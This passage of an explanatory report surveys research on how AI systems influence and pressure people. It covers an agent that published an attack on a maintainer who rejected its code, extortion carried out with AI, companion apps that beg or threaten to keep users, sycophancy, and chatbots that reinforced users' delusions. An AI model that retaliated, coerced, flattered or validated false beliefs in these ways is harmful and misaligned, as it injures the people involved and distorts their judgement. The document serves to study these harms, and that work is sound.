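In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected it. The project required a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had reserved this task for beginners. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

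The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions and tools. Shambaugh, who wrote *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, later published an account from the agent's anonymous operator, who denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When told of a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are one person's estimates, and they rely partly on the account of an operator nobody can identify.

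*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that the agent published the attack to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision to reject its code. The attack had most of what coercion requires, because Shambaugh valued his reputation and the agent could damage it in public. But the agent published the attack without first threatening to do so if he refused. Giving in couldn't have prevented harm that had already happened, so this looks more like retaliation or public shaming. It would be closer to a threat if Shambaugh had reason to expect further attacks, or if the agent had offered to take the post down in return for accepting the code. The attack may also have made future threats more believable, because other maintainers now know that an agent could attack them publicly if they reject its work.

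The pressure didn't work either. The maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth making, and the agent published an apology. According to Kiener, most theorists think pressure has to succeed to count as coercion. On that view, Shambaugh was at most the target of attempted coercion. The post still harmed him. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post.

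In a similar case, the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test used false identities, rather than a threat, to pressure another maintainer. There seems to be no documented case of an agent threatening a real person on its own initiative and getting what it demanded.

### People who use AI for extortion

Extortion by people who use AI is much better documented. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the victims included government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions, and ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also covers people who sold ransomware they had made with AI, without having to write the code themselves.

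In these cases the coercer is a person, as with ordinary ransomware. AI makes it easier to steal data, find the most damaging parts and write the demand. A victim may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent is behind a message, but the difference matters for prevention, because training a model never to make threats of its own accord doesn't stop it from helping someone else make them. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote.

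Official figures don't show how common this is. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, but many of these scams involved no threat. The FBI also received more than 75,000 complaints of sextortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual images. PPC Land notes that the FBI counted these separately. Many of these threats may not have involved AI.

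### Does dependence give the provider coercive power?

A provider may be able to pressure users without hacking anyone. Its assistant may hold years of someone's notes, know how they like their work done, or be the companion they talk to every night. The provider can raise the price, change the terms or close the service, and the more a user would lose by leaving, the more they might accept.

Several theories of coercion would treat this as coercive power. Scott Anderson holds that one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to limit what the other can do, and AI companies have far more power than any one of their users. On Feinberg's view, even an offer can coerce if the only alternative to accepting it is unacceptable. On David Zimmerman's stricter view, an offer coerces only if the person making it also stops the other from getting something better, as when an employer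 offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. An AI company that stopped users from exporting their data and then raised its price would be doing something similar.

The opposing argument is that a company doesn't coerce people just by selling something they need. Philosophers have long argued over whether employers coerce workers who have to take a job to live. *Coercive Wage Offers* explains that if only threats can coerce, as most twentieth-century scholars assumed, then a job offer cannot, however badly the worker needs it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that charges for a service people rely on is making an offer, so it isn't coercing them. Its users can also go to a competitor, and a company that could exploit its users' dependence may never do so.

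Dependence alone seems too weak to count as coercion, because most landlords and dentists would then be coercing the people who depend on them. Zimmerman's condition is more useful because it depends on what the provider has done. If users of the storage service can download their files and leave, a higher price is just a worse offer. If the provider disables downloads a week before raising the price, it has created the situation that makes users pay.

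The companion app is harder to judge. Even with a full record of the conversations, a competitor's model might not reproduce the character, so the user could be trapped without the company having blocked anything. But the tests of replies to goodbyes showed that some companion apps send messages begging users to stay. A company that has worked to make leaving painful, and then charges people to stay, can less easily claim to be a merchant merely raising prices.

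Dependence may also make an explicit threat unnecessary. Kiener describes an argument that prisoners may feel unable to refuse anything their guards ask, even without a threat. Users are far freer than prisoners, but someone who believes that a company could delete their companion at any time might accept a higher price or share more personal data, even if no one mentions deletion.

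## How does talking with AI change what people think they are dealing with?

People bring some beliefs about AI to their first conversation and form others as they talk. Both kinds of belief affect how much a system influences them. For example, someone who thinks of a companion app as software will probably find it easier to leave than someone who thinks of it as a partner.

### Not worth arguing with

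In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino and a colleague told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each participant's initial position. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

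The reason seems to be that people don't expect to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable, and many explained that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. This was true of the AI in the experiment, which was instructed to keep arguing for one side. But people also object to test whether an argument is any good, and they lose that check if they keep quiet.

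Other evidence is mixed on whether it matters that people know they are talking to an AI. Reason reports that in the GPT-4 debates described earlier, participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. However, these participants were guessing what their opponent was, and whatever made them guess "AI", such as an unusually polished argument, could also have persuaded them. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* also reports little evidence that persuasion depended on the source being an AI.

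These results may differ because of the topics discussed. There are few decisive facts about when to exercise, so someone may keep their view mainly because they defend it. A conversation about a conspiracy theory depends more on evidence, which might persuade people regardless of who presents it.

### Making an AI warmer or colder

The way a system talks can also change what people take it to be. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using relationship-seeking AI, a model that shows personality, claims feelings and signals personal investment in the user.

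They controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards some behaviour. To find theirs, Kirk and colleagues generated thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During a conversation:

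steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets how warm or cold the model is. The researchers used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with five values of λ, from −1 (the coldest version) through 0 (the ordinary model) to 1 (the warmest).

Written instructions can also make a model warm or cold, but users can override them during a conversation. In one test, simulated users asked the AI partway through a conversation to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Models given only written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, although this test used stronger steering than any participant in the main trials experienced.

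The vector also made warmer versions more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Average sycophancy scores rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from the model's agreement with users.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ, either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session with the AI and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Comparisons between the two trials are weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between them.

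### Liking it less and missing it more

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Difference for relationship-seeking AI |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
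| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
| Whether AI assistants really are conscious | +4.9 |

Engagement, attachment and the sense of friendship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), and people liked the warmest version less.

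The appeal also wore off. Relationship-seeking AI was 11 points more engaging in the first session but only about 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Its ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, that gives:

(0.17 + 0.19) × 19 ≈ 6.8 points

Slightly more than half of the change came from people coming to like the colder AI more. Developers who train models on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm personality after a month.

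Meanwhile, participants became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, by about 1.9 points per week across all versions. Their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points per week. Both changes were faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in research on addiction, where people keep wanting something they like less and less.

The comparison is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the rise in sadness came mainly from the final week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The conversations resumed on Monday after each of the first three weeks but ended for good after the fourth, so people could have given a higher rating in the last week without having become more attached. This doesn't affect the finding that warmer AI caused more sadness on average, which rests on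 random assignment.

Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell. About 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, roughly one more fell into this group. The increase was one for every 11 people when they discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI, compared with policy debates with a relationship-avoiding one. The classification uses only the direction of each person's change, however small, so being in this group does not establish that someone is dependent on the AI.

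Relationship-seeking AI made people feel slightly better (by 2.5 points) immediately after a conversation, but this effect also faded. After a month, it made no detectable difference to emotional health (such as anxiety and depression) or social health (such as loneliness). The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. But their emotional health was no worse than that of people who had only one session, so they may have missed a small benefit rather than been harmed.

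### Choosing to say goodbye

At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye.

Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm AI but also unusually common with the coldest one, so there was no detectable difference on average between the warm and cold versions. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest AI, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some may have hoped for a friendlier ending than they got, while others may have been curious.

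Still, people who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than people who didn't (65.6 points compared with 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that about 28% of people said goodbye after a single session. This suggests that many goodbyes are ordinary politeness.

### Beliefs about memory and consciousness

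On average, participants still saw their AI as more of a tool than a friend. But warmth moved their ratings towards "friend" by 14.5 points, one of the largest effects in the study. Emotional topics moved them by 5.7 points and memory of past conversations by 3.0. The effect of warmth appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same.

Warmth also misled people about what the AI remembered. Participants whose AI had no memory of earlier sessions rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. A user who believes an assistant remembers them might think its advice is tailored to their circumstances when it would give much the same advice to anyone.

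A month with a relationship-seeking AI made people rate AI assistants in general, not only the one in the study, as seeming more conscious. It also made them somewhat more inclined to believe that assistants really are conscious, have emotions, and feel pleasure and pain, though most still believed that assistants are not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief a month later.

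These participants changed their minds for a poor reason, whether or not any AI is conscious. The model talked as if it had feelings because researchers had adjusted it to do so, so the way it talked was no better evidence that it had them.

Belief in AI consciousness started from a low level. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most users attributed at least some consciousness to GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner, but people generally attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things. Such answers are also hard to interpret. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can say "ChatGPT is conscious", or that "it cares", without believing it.

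### What short, assigned chats can't show

Kirk and colleagues assigned each participant an AI, had them pick subjects from a menu, and paid them to talk for a few minutes a day. People who use companion apps choose a character, often name it, and talk to it when they feel like it. Someone who sought out a companion during a divorce might become more attached than the study's participants did, and might benefit or suffer more.

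Most of the measures were also self-reports. Random assignment should spread people who exaggerate their feelings evenly across the groups, but if warmth itself affects how people answer, random assignment doesn't correct for that. People were polite to computers in the experiments from the 1990s, and they may be more polite to a friendly AI than to a cold one. The goodbye was the only measure that required people to do something, and on average it did not differ between the warm and cold versions.

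The level of relationship-seeking tested was at least realistic. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, about halfway between the ordinary Llama and the version with the largest effects.

### People who chose a companion

A third of the participants in the main trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, usually with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Unlike the trial, studies of people who do this by choice describe real relationships, but they can't show whether the AI changed these people or they were already different.

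In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the new chatbot differently from their own companion. By the third week, their views of the two had begun to converge, and how they saw their companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. This suggests that people transfer much of their relationship with a companion to a new system within a few conversations. But about a quarter of the participants dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the chatbot.

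For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, six of them with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. The relationships typically began when people lacked support from others, and deepened because the AI was always available and required little in return. They ended when the AI lost its continuity or came to seem inadequate, though some people later went back.

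Participants said that the relationship had eased symptoms of mental illness, taught them social skills and given them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. They also described it as a drug they couldn't quit, and said it made them less interested in relationships with people. Four of the 16 suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. (Some companions also resisted being left, and one threatened suicide, as Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, reports.)

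The reported benefits may be consistent with the lack of benefit in Kirk and colleagues' trial, because an average over the general population could hide real help for a few lonely people. But Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online communities for companion users and contacted people who had spoken publicly about their relationships, so people who had gained little may have been less likely to take part.

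Researchers also disagree about what to call these bonds. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence is not enough to show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

### When a familiar model disappears

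OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o gave researchers an unplanned test of how people saw their AI. The model had been the default in ChatGPT since May 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, then brought it back within days after protests. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

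Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users grieved for a named individual, with one writing, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English under a protest hashtag, so they are evidence of what upset people but not of how common such attachment is.

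Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights (27.7% vs. 14.9%), but not detectably more likely to express grief. Lai calls the removal of choice coercive. But OpenAI didn't threaten users to get something from them, so it seems more accurate to say that it used its power over them.

A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers the whole dispute, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Many posts gave two reasons. For these users, the model was often both a companion and a product they had paid for.

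Users who saw GPT-4o as a single individual could also be wrong about when they were talking to it. Wu recounts that in September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone could therefore have confided in "Rui" and received a reply from a different model.

Knowing how the technology works doesn't necessarily prevent grief. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, found users mourning earlier versions of their companions even as they acknowledged the AI's statements that it had no continuity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika imagined losing various things. They expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology or brand, and only a pet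 ranked higher. Expected disappointment was not noticeably higher for the companion, which suggests they were imagining a loss and not just an inconvenience. However, people often misjudge how they would feel about a loss they have only imagined.

Jiang (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI Lover Disappeared This Summer"), reports that at least two major platforms in China removed user-created characters on 15 July 2026, the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect. One woman had told her companion to wait for her to come home and received a notice that it no longer existed. Some users protested that they had no emotional dependence and were defending their digital intellectual property. Jiang suggests that they were avoiding the word "love". If so, people may understate their attachment to their AI in public, though they may also exaggerate it when they use a protest hashtag.

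How people understand the end of a relationship with an AI companion also seems to affect how they cope. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of companion communities, found that intense grief went together with seeing the companion as humanlike. People who thought the change could be undone got stuck trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

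### Is "friend" a mistake?

Many of these users called their AI a friend. The simplest objection is that a friend cares about you for your own sake, and there is no good evidence that current AI systems do. An AI also can't make the promises a friend can, because its provider decides what it is allowed to recommend, what it remembers and when it is discontinued. Someone who wrongly assumes that a storage assistant would warn them about a bad deal because it seems friendly could lose money.

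But people may call an AI a friend without believing any of this. Readers cry over characters in novels without thinking the characters exist, and a user could treat a companion as a friend in the same way. Grief over a lost model doesn't prove that someone was confused, since people also mourn houses they have sold. This kind of fiction is harmless as long as the person doesn't rely on it when deciding what to buy, whom to trust or what to reveal.

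Kirk and colleagues' results give this view partial support. Warmth changed how conscious AI seemed to participants more than twice as much as it changed their beliefs about whether AI is conscious. But their beliefs did change, after only a month of short conversations that they hadn't chosen. People who keep up a fiction every day for years may find it hard not to start believing some of it.

The young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had good reason to call an AI a "friend" if the word means something that offers company and comfort. But the word implies much more, including loyalty, and people who find an AI comforting can wrongly conclude that it is loyal to them.

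The usual correction is that AI is "just a tool", but this can mislead people too.

| Part of the picture | What "friend" may wrongly suggest | What "just a tool" may wrongly suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it is | It cares about the user | It can't affect the user's feelings or opinions |
| Whose interests it serves | The user's | The user's |
| What it knows and can do | It remembers and understands the user | It does only what the user directs |
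| Who decides | The user and the AI together | The user alone |

Describing an AI assistant as a tool or a friend leaves out its provider. Unlike a hammer's maker, the provider may change how the product works after people start using it, and the assistant may also have a sponsor. In this respect, the assistant is more like a hotel concierge, who can be friendly and useful while working for the hotel. An AI agent also differs from a hammer because it may take steps that its user never asked for.

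Kirk and colleagues used a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", which didn't allow an answer like this. A participant who moved 15 points towards "friend" didn't necessarily end up with a less accurate picture overall. They may have become too confident that the AI cared about them while also correctly noticing that it could influence them.

In Tomaino's experiments, participants who thought of AI as a machine with a fixed position argued less and ended up more persuaded. They were right that there was nobody to convince, but the results suggest that thinking of AI this way can make people easier to persuade.

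## How can AI conversations distort people's view of their own lives?

Many people who talk to an AI every day ask it about their partners, their health and what to do next, and the replies can change how they see their own lives.

### One question, three distortions

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his girlfriend has cancelled three dinners in a row, and asks whether she is manipulating him. The assistant has only his account of her. It could say so and ask what reasons she gave. Instead, it replies that this is a classic sign of manipulation, and he believes it. It then advises him to put protecting himself ahead of talking to her, although he has always thought couples should talk things through. Finally, it writes a message accusing her of playing games, and he sends it unchanged.

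Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, distinguish three things that may have gone wrong here. The man's belief about his girlfriend may be false, his judgement about what matters may not reflect his own values, and the message may not be one he would have chosen to send. They call a person disempowered to the extent that any of these is true. (The example expands on one from Anthropic, whose researchers carried out the study with colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere.)

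These distortions can occur separately. The man may be right that his girlfriend is manipulative but still have sent her a message he finds cruel. He could also act as his values require and still hurt her because he was wrong about the dinners.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. The advice might have displaced the man's belief in talking things through, or it might have helped him notice that he no longer held it. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not they did. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness, and so could harm the patient even if the doctor is scrupulous.

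### How often it could happen

The study covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each type of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's suspicion about a girlfriend would probably count as moderate.

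| What could be distorted | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per 100 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 77,000 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

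The last column assumes that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a very popular one. For beliefs:

100,000,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 77,000 conversations a day

The figure of 77,000 a day counts conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, not people harmed, and one person may have several such conversations. Other companies' models may also behave differently from Claude.

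The classifier makes mistakes too. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that figure counts a moderate conversation marked "severe" as a success. Severe cases are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms could greatly inflate the count. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 in 2,600 harmless conversations as severe, half of the 77,000 would be errors. The initial filter lowered the count, because it removed a little over a tenth of the conversations that should have stayed in.

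The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They consider these minimum figures, since someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so.

### Who is more exposed

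Four "amplifying factors" were associated with higher disempowerment potential in the study. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment to the AI in 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500. Severe "authority projection", or treating the AI's judgement as superior to one's own, appeared in 1 in 3,900. In severe cases of authority projection, some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some of this was probably role play, and the classifier also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master".

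Among conversations with at least moderate potential, those with authority projection or attachment were the most likely to contain signs of actual distortion. This fits the idea that how users see their relationship with an AI affects how much it can mislead them. But this is only a correlation, and someone may come to depend on an AI because of earlier conversations that went wrong.

The risk also varies by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use of Claude.

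### Sent, rated and regretted

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then come back to say "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". But when users had come to believe something false, their ratings stayed above average.

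This difference is a problem for any company that trains models on ratings, because ratings may discourage bad scripts while rewarding false beliefs. A man who loses his girlfriend after sending her an accusing message learns that something went wrong, but if he wrongly decides that she is manipulative, he may never find out and still remember the assistant as perceptive. The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be misled, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that disagreed with them.

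In the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued gradually over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within those subjects.

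The trend could partly come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 3 of every 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 40 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model stops making those errors, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 5% (3 in 60), even though the number of such conversations hasn't changed. The researchers can't tell how much of the rise this explains, and they also suggest that people may have become more willing to discuss their problems with an AI.

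### How a model learns to agree

When Claude could have distorted someone's beliefs, it most often did so by validating what the user already thought. It seldom invented facts. Sycophancy of this kind can develop in the following way:

1. People compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer. Some of them prefer the reply that agrees with them.
2. A preference model, a separate model that learns to predict these choices, starts giving agreement a higher score.
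3. Training adjusts the language model towards replies that score highly.
4. Users approve of the agreeable replies, and the company may use their approval in the next round of training.

Step 3 can turn people's slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. If people choose the agreeing reply 55 times out of 100, the preference model will consistently score agreeing replies slightly higher. A training process that always favoured the higher score would produce a model that agrees almost every time.

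Real training has other influences, and the evidence that it works this way is mixed. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. Picking from more replies did not much change how disempowering the chosen ones were. That preference model was trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so one trained on user approval alone might pick more disempowering replies.

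Sycophancy is common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests by Fanous and colleagues in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases. In 14.7% of cases, a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objected. Anthropic says its newer models are less sycophantic, which makes it harder to attribute the rise in disempowerment potential to sycophancy alone.

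A conversation can then strengthen the effect. Once the man and the assistant have agreed that his girlfriend is manipulative, the text from which the model produces its next reply takes her guilt for granted, and his next question is about why she does it. Meanwhile, he may count each reply as new evidence. Suppose he is 30% confident at the start, and thinks the assistant is four times as likely to say "manipulative" when it is true as when it isn't. Over three such replies, his confidence would rise as follows:

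30% → 63% → 87% → 96%

If the assistant would have agreed with him whatever the truth was, he should still be at 30%.

This matches what the study found about beliefs. In most conversations that could distort users' beliefs, users sought validation and built on it, and the potential for distortion grew over the conversation. For value judgements and actions, that potential usually stayed level because users kept coming back for another verdict or script.

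### What agreement does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on sycophantic AI advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, participants read an AI's reply to an imaginary dilemma, and in the other they spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, and people trusted the sycophantic model more. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, which may differ from what they later did.

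Users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Warning them about it may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to an AI about real conflicts. A label saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt. Perhaps the AI gives people arguments for their own side that still seem good even when they trust the source less.

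The effects may extend beyond the conflict being discussed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes an experiment in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds that interacting with other people may start to seem like hard work compared with talking to AI.

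*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment that seems to contradict all this. The ordinary AI in the experiment was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it made people's choices more alike on average and, where there was a right answer, more accurate. When the AI was made more sycophantic, people's choices still became more alike, but by less.

These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, and found that sycophancy does harm. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also compared having AI advice with having none, and found that even a somewhat sycophantic adviser can be better than no adviser. What the AI knows probably matters too. It may know the answer to a factual question however the user phrases it, but it has no independent knowledge of why someone cancelled dinner. Sycophancy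 can still do harm in factual tasks, since *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research in which it misled people who were solving problems.

### Delusions that grow in long conversations

In the most serious reports, people lost touch with reality while talking to a chatbot for weeks. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also include hallucinations and disordered thought. Delusions have long involved the technology of the day. A 1919 paper describes patients who believed a machine was influencing them through invisible wires.

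*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. He was then admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after he was discharged, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

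*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of a 26-year-old woman who developed psychosis while using a chatbot. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she had worked on language models and hoped the chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something".

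Case reports seldom include the full conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained them for 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. The researchers used an AI model to sort the 391,562 messages by content. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%.

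The researchers classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic (the paper also gives the figure as 80%). This category is broad and includes restating what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. After messages expressing romantic interest, conversations ran on for more than twice as long as others. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have invited affection and stayed longer.

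Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

Moore and colleagues sought out people whom chatbots seemed to have harmed, so their percentages can't be generalized to ordinary users. Without a comparison group, they also can't show which features of these conversations are unusual. Most of the chats were with the now-retired GPT-4o, but the researchers also found sycophancy and delusions in chats with GPT-5.

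### How common are these episodes?

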